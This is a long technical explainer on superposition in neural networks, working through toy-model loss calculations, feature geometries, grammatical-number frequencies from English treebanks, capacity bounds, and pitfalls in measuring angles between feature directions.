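Superposition gives the lower loss when *p*²/3 < *p*/3 − *p*²/4, which means *p* < 4/7, or about 0.57, so the features don't have to be very rare. But an active grammatical feature doesn't vary in strength, since a noun is either plural or not. If each feature always has strength 1 when active, the loss is 2*p*² with superposition and *p* − *p*² without it, and the threshold drops to 1/3.

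| Density *p* | Keep one (varying strength) | Opposites (varying strength) | Keep one (on or off) | Opposites (on or off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0008 | 0.0475 | 0.0050 |
| 1/3 | 0.083 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.245 | 0.653 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0 | 2 |

When feature strengths vary, dropping one feature produces 19 times as much loss as superposition at *p* = 0.05, but a quarter as much at *p* = 1.

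These calculations hold the weights fixed, but training can lower the loss a little. At *p* = 4/7, slightly longer vectors reduce the loss of the opposite arrangement from 0.109 to about 0.105, so the true threshold is a bit higher. Tom McGrath of DeepMind describes a third arrangement in a comment that accompanies the toy-model paper, where he solved this case exactly for a model without biases. When both features were dense and important, the best weights were about 0.71 for both, so that the model outputs the average of the two features for each. The loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as when the model keeps one feature and uses a bias for the other.

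Elhage and colleagues mapped the choice by varying the density and the importance of the second feature, from a tenth of the first feature's importance to ten times it. They trained ten models at each setting and compared the results with the calculated losses. The map has three regions, in which the model ignores the second feature, gives it the dimension, or stores both as opposites. With varying strengths, the same arithmetic as above puts the edge of the superposition region at

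*p* = 4*r* / (2 + 5*r*)

where *r* is the smaller importance divided by the larger. Equal importance gives 4/7 again. If one feature matters ten times as much as the other, superposition wins only below *p* = 0.16. The best arrangement changes abruptly at these edges, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change.

They drew the same map for three features in two dimensions. In this case, one feature can also have a dimension to itself while the other two share the remaining dimension, in opposite directions. A language model could store grammatical number this way.

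Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, generalize the calculation to any model that already represents *m* features at right angles. Adding another feature opposite an existing one removes the loss from ignoring the new feature, but adds the error made when both are active, multiplied by the probability that they are active together. For rare, independent features, the loss removed is always larger than the loss added, so a model with no superposition is never the best. They also trained much larger versions, with 10,000 equally important features of which 50 were active on average. Every model represented more features than it had dimensions, but narrow models still left many out, even though all the features were statistically identical. Models represented all the features only above a certain width.

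### Fractions of a dimension

To see what happens between pairs and pentagons, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. A feature orthogonal to all others has D = 1. A feature with an exact opposite has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the triangle, each of the other two directions adds 0.25 to the sum, so D = 1/1.5 = 2/3.

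The average number of dimensions per feature did not fall smoothly as sparsity rose. It lingered at 1 and again at 1/2, where the 30 dimensions hold 60 features in antipodal pairs. Individual features clustered at a few more values, which Elhage and colleagues matched to shapes:

| D | Shape | Features and dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron | 4 in 3 |
| 2/3 | triangle | 3 in 2 |
| 1/2 | antipodal pair | 2 in 1 |
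| 2/5 | pentagon | 5 in 2 |
| 3/8 | square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 in 3 |
| 0 | not represented | |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere. The shapes occupied orthogonal subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and a pair perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle has D = 2/3 and each in the pair has D = 1/2, so the five values add up to three, the number of dimensions. A feature in a 30-dimensional model may therefore overlap with only one or two others.

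The shapes distort when features differ in density. In a pentagon where every feature had a density of 0.05, making one feature denser pushed the others away from it, and making it sparser drew them closer. When it was about 2.5 times sparser than the rest, the other four features collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the model stopped representing the sparse one.

However, features in a trained model can overlap even when there are enough dimensions for each to have its own. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate these results that included 20 features in 20 dimensions. About 8% of the features still overlapped substantially at 95% sparsity, and about 82% did at 99%, because the models had too little training. A language model's feature for a rare grammatical form might overlap with others for the same reason.

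### Features that occur together, and features that never do

Grammatical properties depend on one another. English past tense appears only on verbs, and no noun is singular and plural at once. Elhage and colleagues trained models on two kinds of linked features. In a correlated set, all the features are active on the same inputs, but their strengths vary independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

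With two correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, training put the members of each pair at right angles. With two anticorrelated pairs, it put the members of each pair in opposite directions. This is because overlap does harm only when both features are active, so features that always occur together need orthogonal directions, while features that never occur together can share an axis without harm.

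The first effect held in a larger model with ten dimensions and two correlated sets of ten features. The features within each set were nearly orthogonal, and all of the substantial overlap was between the sets. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. Someone who examined only inputs from one set would find ten features in ten dimensions and no sign of superposition, though the whole model stores twenty features.

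When there were too few dimensions even for that, correlated features lay side by side. Three correlated pairs in two dimensions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. In denser data, pairs began to merge, each into a single direction that represented only the sum of its two features. One pair had merged at densities between roughly 0.05 and 0.15, and all three had by about 0.25. Later theory examines in more detail how correlations shape the arrangement, but these small experiments are already directly relevant to grammatical number.

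### When the hidden layer has neurons

The hidden vector h, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues also trained versions with a ReLU on the hidden layer, as in an MLP. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature at feature densities above about 0.5. Below 0.04, every neuron represented several features, and every feature used a pair of neurons.

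They then showed that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. The task was to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were dense, each neuron served one feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons served several, and at a density of 0.001 all of them did. An MLP that computes a verb's number could in principle use neurons that also do many other jobs.

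### How dense is the plural?

The toy model's prediction for grammatical number depends on how often plurals occur. Universal Dependencies, a project that labels texts in many languages with a common set of grammatical tags, publishes counts. Its *UD English EWT* describes a corpus of 254,820 words from English blogs, newsgroups, emails, reviews and answers to online questions. The project's *Treebank Statistics* for EWT lists 43,075 common nouns, of which 10,112, or 23%, are plural. Another 252 are words like "clothes" that have only a plural form. For GUM, a second English corpus, *Treebank Statistics* lists 9,822 plurals among 35,511 common nouns, or 28%.

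Here is how the EWT counts look as shares of all words:

| Kind of word in EWT | Count | Share of all words |
|---|---|---|
| Plural common nouns | 10,112 | 4.0% |
| All words tagged plural | 19,940 | 7.8% |
| All words tagged singular | 76,986 | 30.2% |
| All words with a number tag | 97,185 | 38.1% |

The 19,940 include pronouns such as "they", verb forms such as "are" and determiners such as "these". The counts cover words rather than tokens, so the densities in a model would differ slightly.

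So "plural" is a sparse feature by the toy model's standards. Its density is below 1/3 among common nouns and far below 1/3 among all words. It is still very common compared with most of what a language model stores. Elhage and colleagues mention people with a modest public presence, whose names probably make up fewer than one in a million tokens. Plural common nouns occur at about 40,000 times that frequency.

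### One feature or two?

Singular and plural behave like one of the anticorrelated sets in the experiments. About 62% of the words in EWT have no number, 30% are singular and nearly 8% are plural. The toy model can store this on one axis, with plural written as 1 and singular as −1:

| Word | h | Plural output, ReLU(h) | Singular output, ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | −1 | 0 | 1 |
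| quickly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every output is correct. In the formula from Guo and colleagues, the probability that both features are active is zero, so storing them as opposites adds no error at any density. The thresholds of 4/7 and 1/3 don't apply because they assume the two features are independent.

Is this superposition? If singular and plural are two features, then W = (1, −1) stores two features in one dimension. The matrix WᵀW is

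| | plural | singular |
|---|---|---|
| plural | 1 | −1 |
| singular | −1 | 1 |

which has no inverse, so the model meets the algebraic definition of superposition, and each feature has D = 1/2. If number is one feature with the values 1, −1 and 0, the same weights give it a dedicated dimension with D = 1. The network and its outputs are identical in both cases. Only the way of counting has changed.

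Feature strengths in the toy model are never negative, so it is more natural to count singular and plural as two features than as one. Elhage and colleagues are less definite about real models. Their examples of features include a singular-plural direction in word vectors, which treats number as one feature. But they lean towards a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. A ReLU neuron's output can't be negative, so a single neuron could not separate singular, plural and no number by sign. A large enough network might well have one neuron for singular and another for plural, which would make them two features under that definition.

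Saying that grammatical number is in superposition is not very informative without specifying what else shares its axis. If the axis represents only singular and plural, as opposite directions, the superposition and orthogonal-directions accounts do not conflict.

### What the model predicts for number

One prediction is that singular and plural point in opposite directions. Another is that number and tense should have orthogonal directions, even if the model's residual stream is full of overlapping features. Both properties appear on finite verbs ("were" is plural and past), so they are correlated across a text as a whole, and the experiments with correlated sets suggest that a model should represent such features orthogonally. This is another reason why the small cosine that Klerings and colleagues found between tense and aspect fits both accounts.

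The two accounts differ on unrelated features. Suppose that a model represents singular and plural as opposite directions, and that a rare feature, such as a mention of chess, lies exactly along the singular direction. The model would then register chess on every singular word, or about 30% of the text, which is far worse than not representing chess at all. If the chess direction instead had a cosine of 0.1 with the singular direction, a singular word would produce a false chess reading of 0.1, which a small negative bias would remove. The toy model therefore allows many rare features to overlap slightly with the number axis, but does not allow one to lie along it.

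If a model marks only plurals and treats singular as the default, the other end of the axis is free for another feature. Suppose "plural noun" is an on-or-off feature with a density of 4%, and a much rarer, independent feature could use the free end. By the same arithmetic as before, sharing the axis is better than leaving the rare feature out unless "plural noun" is more than about 24 times as important as the rare feature. A feature that never appears on plural nouns, such as past tense, could use the free end without adding any error, whatever its importance. If models encode number this way, the "plural noun" direction should have a clearly negative cosine with the direction of some feature that rarely or never occurs with it, which the orthogonal account doesn't predict.

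In the toy model, the experimenter sets each feature's importance as a constant, and nobody knows what value grammatical number would have on that scale. Agreement errors increase the loss in nearly every sentence, which suggests that number has high importance and therefore a dedicated dimension. But "Toy Models of Superposition" lists estimating the importance curve of a real model among its open questions.

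### What may not carry over

Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. They expect real networks to show superposition and to have both neurons that represent one feature and neurons that represent several. They are much less sure about the geometry, which they suspect is partly a quirk of the toy model. The predictions about opposite and orthogonal directions come from that geometry, so they deserve the same caution.

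Some of the details depend on design and training choices that differ in language models. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, replicated the phase diagrams and found that they looked quite different with other activation functions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) showed that increasing weight decay, a common training penalty that shrinks weights, was enough to move the toy model smoothly from representing nearly every feature to representing about as many as it had dimensions.

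The toy model also differs from a language model in architecture, data and loss. It has no transformer layers, and it has to reproduce its own input. A language model has to predict the next token, so storing a feature is useful only if it helps with a prediction. Knowing that "keys" is plural helps greatly if a verb is coming and hardly at all if the sentence ends there, whereas a toy feature is equally important every time it occurs.

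Transformers also differ from the toy model in how they filter interference. The toy model applies a ReLU immediately after every reading, and superposition helps only because of that ReLU. When an attention head copies number from "keys" to "cabinet", the copying itself is linear, so any interference the head picks up from other features of "keys" is copied into the residual stream at "cabinet" along with the signal.

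## How frequency and correlation change the arrangement

The first toy models mostly used features that were equally common and occurred independently. Grammatical features are far more common than most other features a model stores, and they depend heavily on one another. Theoretical work since 2025 covers both differences.

### Why frequent features get cleaner directions

Suppose two on-or-off features are active on fractions *p* and *q* of tokens, and their directions have a cosine of *c*. Whenever one feature is active, a linear reading of the other picks up a false signal of *c*, so the squared error averages about (*p* + *q*)*c*² per token. If each feature occurs once in a million tokens, that is 0.000002*c*². If one of them is instead "plural common noun", which is active on 4% of tokens, the same angle produces about 20,000 times as much error.

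*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues in general terms that a frequent feature tends to get a cleaner direction because its overlap with other features causes errors on more examples. Packing rare or unimportant features together adds less to the loss. A ReLU can filter out some of the error, but reducing overlap with the plural direction still lowers the loss much more than reducing overlap with a rare one.

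Frequency also affects which features a model leaves out. When weight decay keeps superposition weak, the toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* leaves out the rarest features, and its loss is close to their total frequency. Grammatical number would be near the top of any ranking by frequency, so it would be among the last features left out.

### Interference that helps

Lucas Prieto and colleagues at Imperial College London study correlated features in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They use the looser definition of superposition, which requires only that features overlap and can be recovered. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it to within a set tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. They measure recovery by R², the share of the feature's variance that the decoder explains.

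Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference between linear and ReLU decoders with two rare, independent features stored in one dimension. A linear decoder explains at most half the variance of each feature, while a ReLU decoder explains nearly all of it.

Singular and plural can be in linear or non-linear superposition, depending on which words are included. Suppose a model encodes number as a single value *h*, which is 1 for plural words, −1 for singular words and 0 for words with no number. Among words that have a number, (1 + *h*)/2 gives "plural" exactly, so the superposition is linear. Across all the words in the EWT corpus, the best linear decoder explains only about 39% of the variance of "plural" and 79% of that of "singular", so the superposition is non-linear at any strict tolerance.

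The main finding of Prieto and colleagues is that interference between correlated features can help. As an example, take three features: "singular", "plural" and "has number", which is active whenever either of the others is. A model can write them in two dimensions as

- singular: (−0.71, 0.41)
- plural: (0.71, 0.41)
- has number: (0, 0.82)

Reading each feature along its own written direction, with no ReLU, gives:

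| Word | Plural reading | Singular reading |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 | −1/3 + 1/3 = 0 |
| dog | −1/3 + 1/3 = 0 | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 |
| quickly | 0 | 0 |

The second number in each sum is the interference from "has number". It supplies the missing one-third when the feature being read is present and cancels the false signal when that feature is absent. Three features fit into two dimensions without error because the third feature is always the sum of the other two. The earlier rule that each feature needs its own dimension to be read exactly assumed that features could occur in any combination.

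This kind of code also needs smaller weights. If a model uses a ReLU to filter interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of features. In the example, they add up to only 2, the number of dimensions. Weight decay therefore favors codes that use correlation, especially when dimensions are scarce.

### Ten thousand words in a narrow layer

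To test this on real correlations, Prieto and colleagues built a setup called Bag-of-Words Superposition. They took Wikipedia text, dropped very common function words, and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. Each training example is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They then trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to compress and rebuild these lists.

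The learned directions for the months of the year formed a circle, matching how the months appear in text, where January is near February and December more often than near August. No two months had orthogonal directions, but a linear decoder still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. The direction for "Christmas" pointed towards the winter months, so "December" in a passage helped the model reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months appeared together, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled.

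Rarer words depended on their context even more. The model could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in real passages the R² was above 0.5. Related words raised a word's reconstructed value, and a negative bias with a ReLU suppressed that value in similar passages that didn't contain the word. Such a code works less well for unusual combinations like "Christmas in July", an example from Vompa (2026), *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*.

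With 800 dimensions and a threshold of R² = 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The threshold is loose because a decoder can meet it with nearly half the variance unexplained.

The arrangement also changed with width. In a small synthetic version with twelve month-like features, the ReLU model arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten it stored them as antipodal pairs, and with twelve it gave each its own orthogonal direction. In the Wikipedia models, the months became nearly orthogonal at a width where the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered arrangement. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the months being more common and therefore receiving more of the model's capacity.

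Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, independently explain the circle. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, and the paper proves that this symmetry produces the circle in simple word vectors. The circle remains even when they remove every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to an underlying variable, which here would be the time of year, that also affects which other words appear near each month.

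### What this suggests for grammatical features

These experiments did not include grammatical features, so we can only infer what they imply about number. Number appears on 38% of the words in EWT, which makes it more like the 522 frequent words than like "Beatles", so we would expect a linear decoder to recover it well. Its direction might also become orthogonal to the others at a width where rarer features still overlap. This is less certain, because the 522 words were linearly readable while still overlapping.

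The analogy is also loose. The bag-of-words vocabulary omits common function words, probably including "is", "are" and "they", which mark much of the agreement in English. It treats "key" and "keys" as two separate words, with no feature for the difference in number. Each example pools many lines of text, whereas a residual stream belongs to a single token.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a theory closer to grammar. They treat every word as a bundle of yes-or-no attributes, each of which affects the surrounding words independently of the rest. For word vectors built from co-occurrence counts, they prove that each attribute then gets its own axis, orthogonal to the others. When the effects are weak, the variance along an axis is proportional to

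*s*(1 + *q*)²

where *s* is how strongly the attribute shapes its context and *q* is the frequency of its rarer value divided by that of its commoner one. In EWT, 23% of common nouns are plural, so *q* is about 0.31. An equally influential attribute that was evenly split would have *q* = 1, so the plural axis has about 43% of its variance. Number could still have a prominent axis if *s* is large, as it may be for a property that determines the form of nearby verbs.

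Their tests on Wikipedia include analogies such as "hand is to hands as rat is to rats", which hold when the plural adds the same vector to every noun. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to models that predict the next word. In this account, linguistic concepts emerge as principal components of a matrix recording which words follow which contexts. The right angles come partly from the method, as in Nava and Wyart's theory, and neither theory proves that a transformer's layers preserve those angles.

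### Groups of features that exclude one another

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) argue that mutual exclusion may matter more than sparsity. Even common features can share dimensions if they never occur together.

Their toy model has the same form as that of Elhage and colleagues, with 40 features, split into two groups of 20, in 12 dimensions. For each input, each group independently has a 75% chance of having one random feature active, and otherwise has none. After training, features overlapped within each group but were orthogonal to those in the other group. Each group occupied five dimensions, and the model left 5.9% of the variance unexplained. A simplex for 20 exclusive values would need 19 dimensions, so the ReLU lets the model use far fewer dimensions with a small error.

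If {singular, plural} and {past, present} are two such groups, each should have its own axis, with its two values at opposite ends, and the axes should be at right angles. The original toy model predicts the same arrangement for finite verbs such as "were", which is both plural and past.

Nouns are a less clear case because English nouns have no tense, so "singular noun", "plural noun", "past verb" and "present verb" all exclude one another and form a single group of four. A ReLU model can store them without error at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), whichever feature goes at each point. "Singular noun" could be opposite "past verb" just as well as "plural noun", so exclusion alone doesn't explain why noun number should have its own axis. The theory of Korchinski and colleagues provides a reason, because it gives an axis to any property that distinguishes "key" from "keys" in the same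 way that it distinguishes "dog" from "dogs".

Huang and Hahn then looked for such groups in real models, where nobody knows the features in advance. Their method rotates the space and divides it into blocks so that every vector within a block lies close to some other vector. Points in a block that contains a single group fall along a few lines and have near neighbors, while mixing groups spreads the points out. The method recovered the correct groups in the toy model. In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn changed one piece of information in the input at a time and measured how concentrated its effect was in a few blocks. The average score over five tests was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation. The method makes the blocks orthogonal by construction, so the scores show that information is concentrated in separate blocks but not that the model's own directions are exactly at right angles.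 None of the tests involved grammatical number.

### How many features fit

Frequency matters in another way, because every active feature adds interference to the readings of the others. Garg and colleagues prove how much width a model needs as the number of active features rises. Suppose the stream stores *m* features as a sum of written directions, with values between −1 and 1 and at most *k* of them nonzero at once. One fixed linear reading per feature must come within ε of the true value, for every feature and every allowed input. Then:

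- a width proportional to *k*² log *m* is sufficient
- a width proportional to (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) is necessary

The constants depend on ε, and the second result requires ε to be larger than √5 *k*^1.5/√*m*. A decoder that can use any method needs a width proportional to only *k* log(*m*/*k*). The second result also holds for on-or-off features when a reading only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not change this.

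The proof of the first result uses random directions. If every pair of directions has a cosine smaller than ε/*k*, then *k* active features together produce interference smaller than ε. The chance that some pair among *m* random directions exceeds that limit in *d* dimensions is below *m*² exp(−*d*ε²/2*k*²), so a suitable set of directions must exist once

*d* > 4*k*² ln *m* / ε²

For a million on-or-off features and ε = 0.5, which is just small enough to tell present from absent, the formula gives about 221*k*² dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions are therefore enough to represent any four features at once, but not any five.

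This guarantee covers every possible combination, including ones that never occur in text. Vompa asks instead for a high chance of success on one combination, fixed before someone draws the directions at random. If the stream has no other noise, a width of

*d* ≥ 2*k* ln(2*m*/δ) / ε²

keeps every reading within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With δ = 1% and the other values as before, this is about 153*k*, and 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active features.

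| Active features | Width sufficient for every combination | Width sufficient for one combination, 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,540 | 610 |
| 10 | 22,100 | 1,530 |
| 26 | 149,400 | 3,980 |

These widths are sufficient but may be larger than necessary, and a trained model can choose its directions better than at random.

The formulas also suggest a reason to keep grammar separate, though neither paper draws this conclusion. Suppose ten features are active on a token and four of them are grammatical. If the model gives grammar 21 dimensions of its own, only the other six active features share the rest. Including those 21 dimensions, the width sufficient for every combination falls from about 22,100 to 7,980, and the width for one combination falls from 1,530 to 940. Because grammatical features are active often, moving them out of the shared space reduces interference on nearly every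 token.

### Overlap that carries generalization

All of these bounds treat overlap as harmful. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) acknowledged that orthogonal patterns prevent interference, but objected that they also prevent automatic generalization. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network does the same if its patterns for the two animals overlap.

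For example, the chimpanzee pattern might be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the gorilla pattern (0.8, 0, 0.6). All apes share the first entry, and the other two are each specific to one species. To learn that chimpanzees like onions, the network adds the chimpanzee pattern to the weights that read out "likes onions". The score for chimpanzees rises by 1 and the score for gorillas by 0.64. With orthogonal patterns, the gorilla score would not have changed. If the network then learns that gorillas dislike onions and subtracts the gorilla pattern, the weights become (0, 0.6, −0.6). The shared part has cancelled, leaving weights only on the entries that distinguish the two species.

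But the features in this example are orthogonal. The animals' patterns overlap because both contain "ape", which has its own axis. The patterns for "dogs" and "keys" can also overlap because both contain "plural", even if the plural direction is at right angles to every other feature. This overlap is enough for a model to extend agreement to a new noun, as in Studdiford and Misra's experiment with invented nouns. Hinton and colleagues also expected a system to use separate modules for completely different kinds of things, which is close to the arrangement in Huang and Hahn's toy model.

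Under the recent revival of the argument, the directions of related *features* should also overlap. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested this on the initial token vectors of Google's Gemma 3 models. They estimated each of 28 axes of meaning, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites. In the 12-billion-parameter model, many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in a space of more than a thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.03 or less. The cosines also had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlations between people's survey ratings on the same scales.

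In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) found the same pattern in the middle layers of two Llama models, using 32 axes. If the axes were orthogonal, three of them would account for 9.4% of the total variance, but the first three principal components accounted for more than 45% in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Moving a word along one axis also changed the model's ratings of it on the others, roughly in proportion to the cosines between the axes. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" would also make the model more likely to call it soft.

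These results show that overlap depends on meaning, but not that the underlying features overlap. Suppose "kind" is (0.5, 0.87, 0) and "soft" is (0.5, 0, 0.87), where the first entry stands for "good". Their cosine is 0.25, within the range that Kozlowski and colleagues report, yet the vectors combine three orthogonal features in three dimensions. An axis estimated from words like "kind" and "cruel" will contain whatever else those words have in common.

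Feature directions can overlap because the model has too few dimensions or because the overlap carries meaning. In the first case, if the features are independent, the model should overlap those that rarely occur together, and it gains if it can bring the angles closer to 90 degrees. In the second case, the overlapping features are related, and removing the overlap can lose information. When Kozlowski and colleagues rescaled the token vectors to remove correlations between directions, the match with human ratings fell by about 20%.

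Forced overlap should also shrink as a model gets wider, while overlap that is useful in itself need not. The months in Prieto and colleagues' experiments are an intermediate case, because their overlap followed meaning but disappeared once the model was wide enough. In the Llama models, overlap persisted at a width of 8,192, though the first three components explained less than at a width of 3,072. This comparison can't distinguish the two explanations, because it covers only two models, which also differ in other ways.

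None of these measurements included grammatical number. If the argument extends to it, the plural direction should overlap most with features about quantity, such as "many" or "a group of things", and there is no obvious reason for it to overlap with tense. Such an overlap would help a model with "dogs", which is plural in both form and meaning, but would push it toward the wrong number for "furniture", which is grammatically singular even when it refers to several things.

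## What the angle between two directions can show

To test predictions like these, researchers have to measure the angles between directions in a trained model. They often find a cosine close to zero. Two directions picked at random in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this result on its own is weak evidence for the orthogonal account.

### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

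The cosine of the angle between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√*d*. To see why, we can rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first entry of the second direction's unit vector. This entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages zero. The squares of the vector's *d* entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/*d*, and the typical size of an entry is the square root of that.

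| Width of the stream | Typical cosine, 1/√*d* | Angle for 95% of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 512 (Pythia-70M) | 0.044 | 85° to 95° |
| 768 (BERT-base) | 0.036 | 86° to 94° |
| 4,096 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.016 | 88° to 92° |

If a model stores features along almost orthogonal directions, as in superposition, most unrelated pairs will fall in these ranges. About 80% of random pairs in 4,096 dimensions would be closer to a right angle than the tense and aspect directions that Klerings and colleagues found. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* points out that a cosine would have to be clearly smaller than the random level to be evidence that orthogonality is not just due to chance.

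Noise makes it hard to establish that two directions are orthogonal, because it pulls the measured cosine towards zero even when the true cosine is not zero. If two directions have a true cosine of 0.3, and each estimate contains random error as large as the direction vector itself, the measured cosine will be around 0.15.

The typical cosine between random directions can also be higher than 1/√*d*. That formula applies when directions are spread evenly over all the dimensions, but a model's vectors may vary mostly within a few of them. The standard participation ratio measures this spread as the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal axes. If the ratio were 100 in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, directions drawn with the same spread would have a typical cosine of 0.1. A safer baseline is the cosine obtained by running the same estimation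 method on meaningless labels, such as a random split of a list of nouns into two groups.

### Three ways to estimate a direction

Researchers mostly use one of three methods, here with "plural" as the example:

- **Difference of class means.** Average the vectors of plural words, average those of singular words, and subtract. If nothing else differs between the groups, this estimates the written direction.
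- **Logistic regression.** Find the weights w and bias *b* for which 1/(1 + exp(−(w · h + *b*))) best predicts whether a word with vector h is plural. The weights are a reading direction.
- **Linear discriminant analysis (LDA).** Compute Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight on directions in which words of the same class already vary a lot. The result is also a reading direction.

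These methods can disagree about whether two features are orthogonal. Suppose a model writes number along (1, 0, 0), tense along (0, 1, 0) and a third feature, whether the sentence is a question, along (1, 1, 1). Each feature takes the values 1 and −1, and all eight combinations are equally common. The differences of means for number and tense are then proportional to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so their cosine is 0. But reading number along (1, 0, 0) would mix in the question feature. With a little random noise in the stream, LDA and logistic regression with a weak penalty on its weights both give almost exactly (1, 0, −1) for number and (0, 1, −1) for tense. Each of these directions reads its own feature without mixing in the other two, and the cosine between them is 0.5.

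The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose there is no question feature, but number and tense have a correlation of 0.3 in the researcher's sample. Plural words are then more often past tense than singular ones, so the difference of means for number includes some of the tense direction, and vice versa. The differences are proportional to (1, 0.3, 0) for number and (0.3, 1, 0) for tense.

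| Sample | Cosine from class means | Cosine from LDA or logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| A third feature overlaps both | 0 | 0.5 |
| Number and tense are correlated | 0.55 | 0 |

The model encodes number and tense in orthogonal directions in both cases. Balancing the sample or comparing pairs of words that differ only in number would fix the problem in the second case. Neither change would make the methods agree in the first case, because the methods estimate different things.

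Written and reading directions also respond differently to a change of coordinates. Doubling the first coordinate of the stream and halving every weight that reads it leaves the model's readings the same, but it doubles the first entry of each written direction and halves the first entry of each reading direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no rule converts one kind of direction into the other consistently under every invertible change of coordinates. A conversion requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. A cosine between a probe's weights and a difference of means is therefore meaningful only relative to a chosen inner product.

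Klerings and colleagues used a variant of LDA from the 2024 work on categories and hierarchies. For each class, such as "past", it multiplies the class mean by the pseudo-inverse of that class's own covariance matrix, then rescales the resulting vector by the length of the class mean's projection onto it. Their tense direction is the "future" vector minus the "past" vector. A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million separate entries, and they had 1,543 labeled sentences, so the noise problem may well apply here.

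### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that there is no obvious reason for the standard inner product (the dot product) to reflect meaning. They study the last step of a language model, where the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). Here λ is the final vector for the context and γ is the word's output vector.

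The output probabilities depend only on the dot products between the context vector and the output vectors. Suppose the difference between the plural and singular output vectors is (1, 0), the difference between past and present is (0, 1), and the context vector is (2, 3). Plural then scores 2 higher than singular, and past scores 3 higher than present. If the tense difference is instead (0.6, 0.8) and the context vector is (2, 2.25), the score differences are still 2 for number and 1.2 + 1.8 = 3 for tense, but the cosine between the two directions is 0.6 instead of 0. In general, applying any invertible matrix A to the output vectors and its inverse transpose to the context vectors leaves every dot product unchanged. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine the angle.

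Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product based on how concepts relate to each other. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is any inner product that is zero for every pair of causally separable concepts.

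To estimate one, they assume that the values of two separable concepts are unrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads to

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The assumption leaves one scale per dimension undetermined, and they set all of these to 1.

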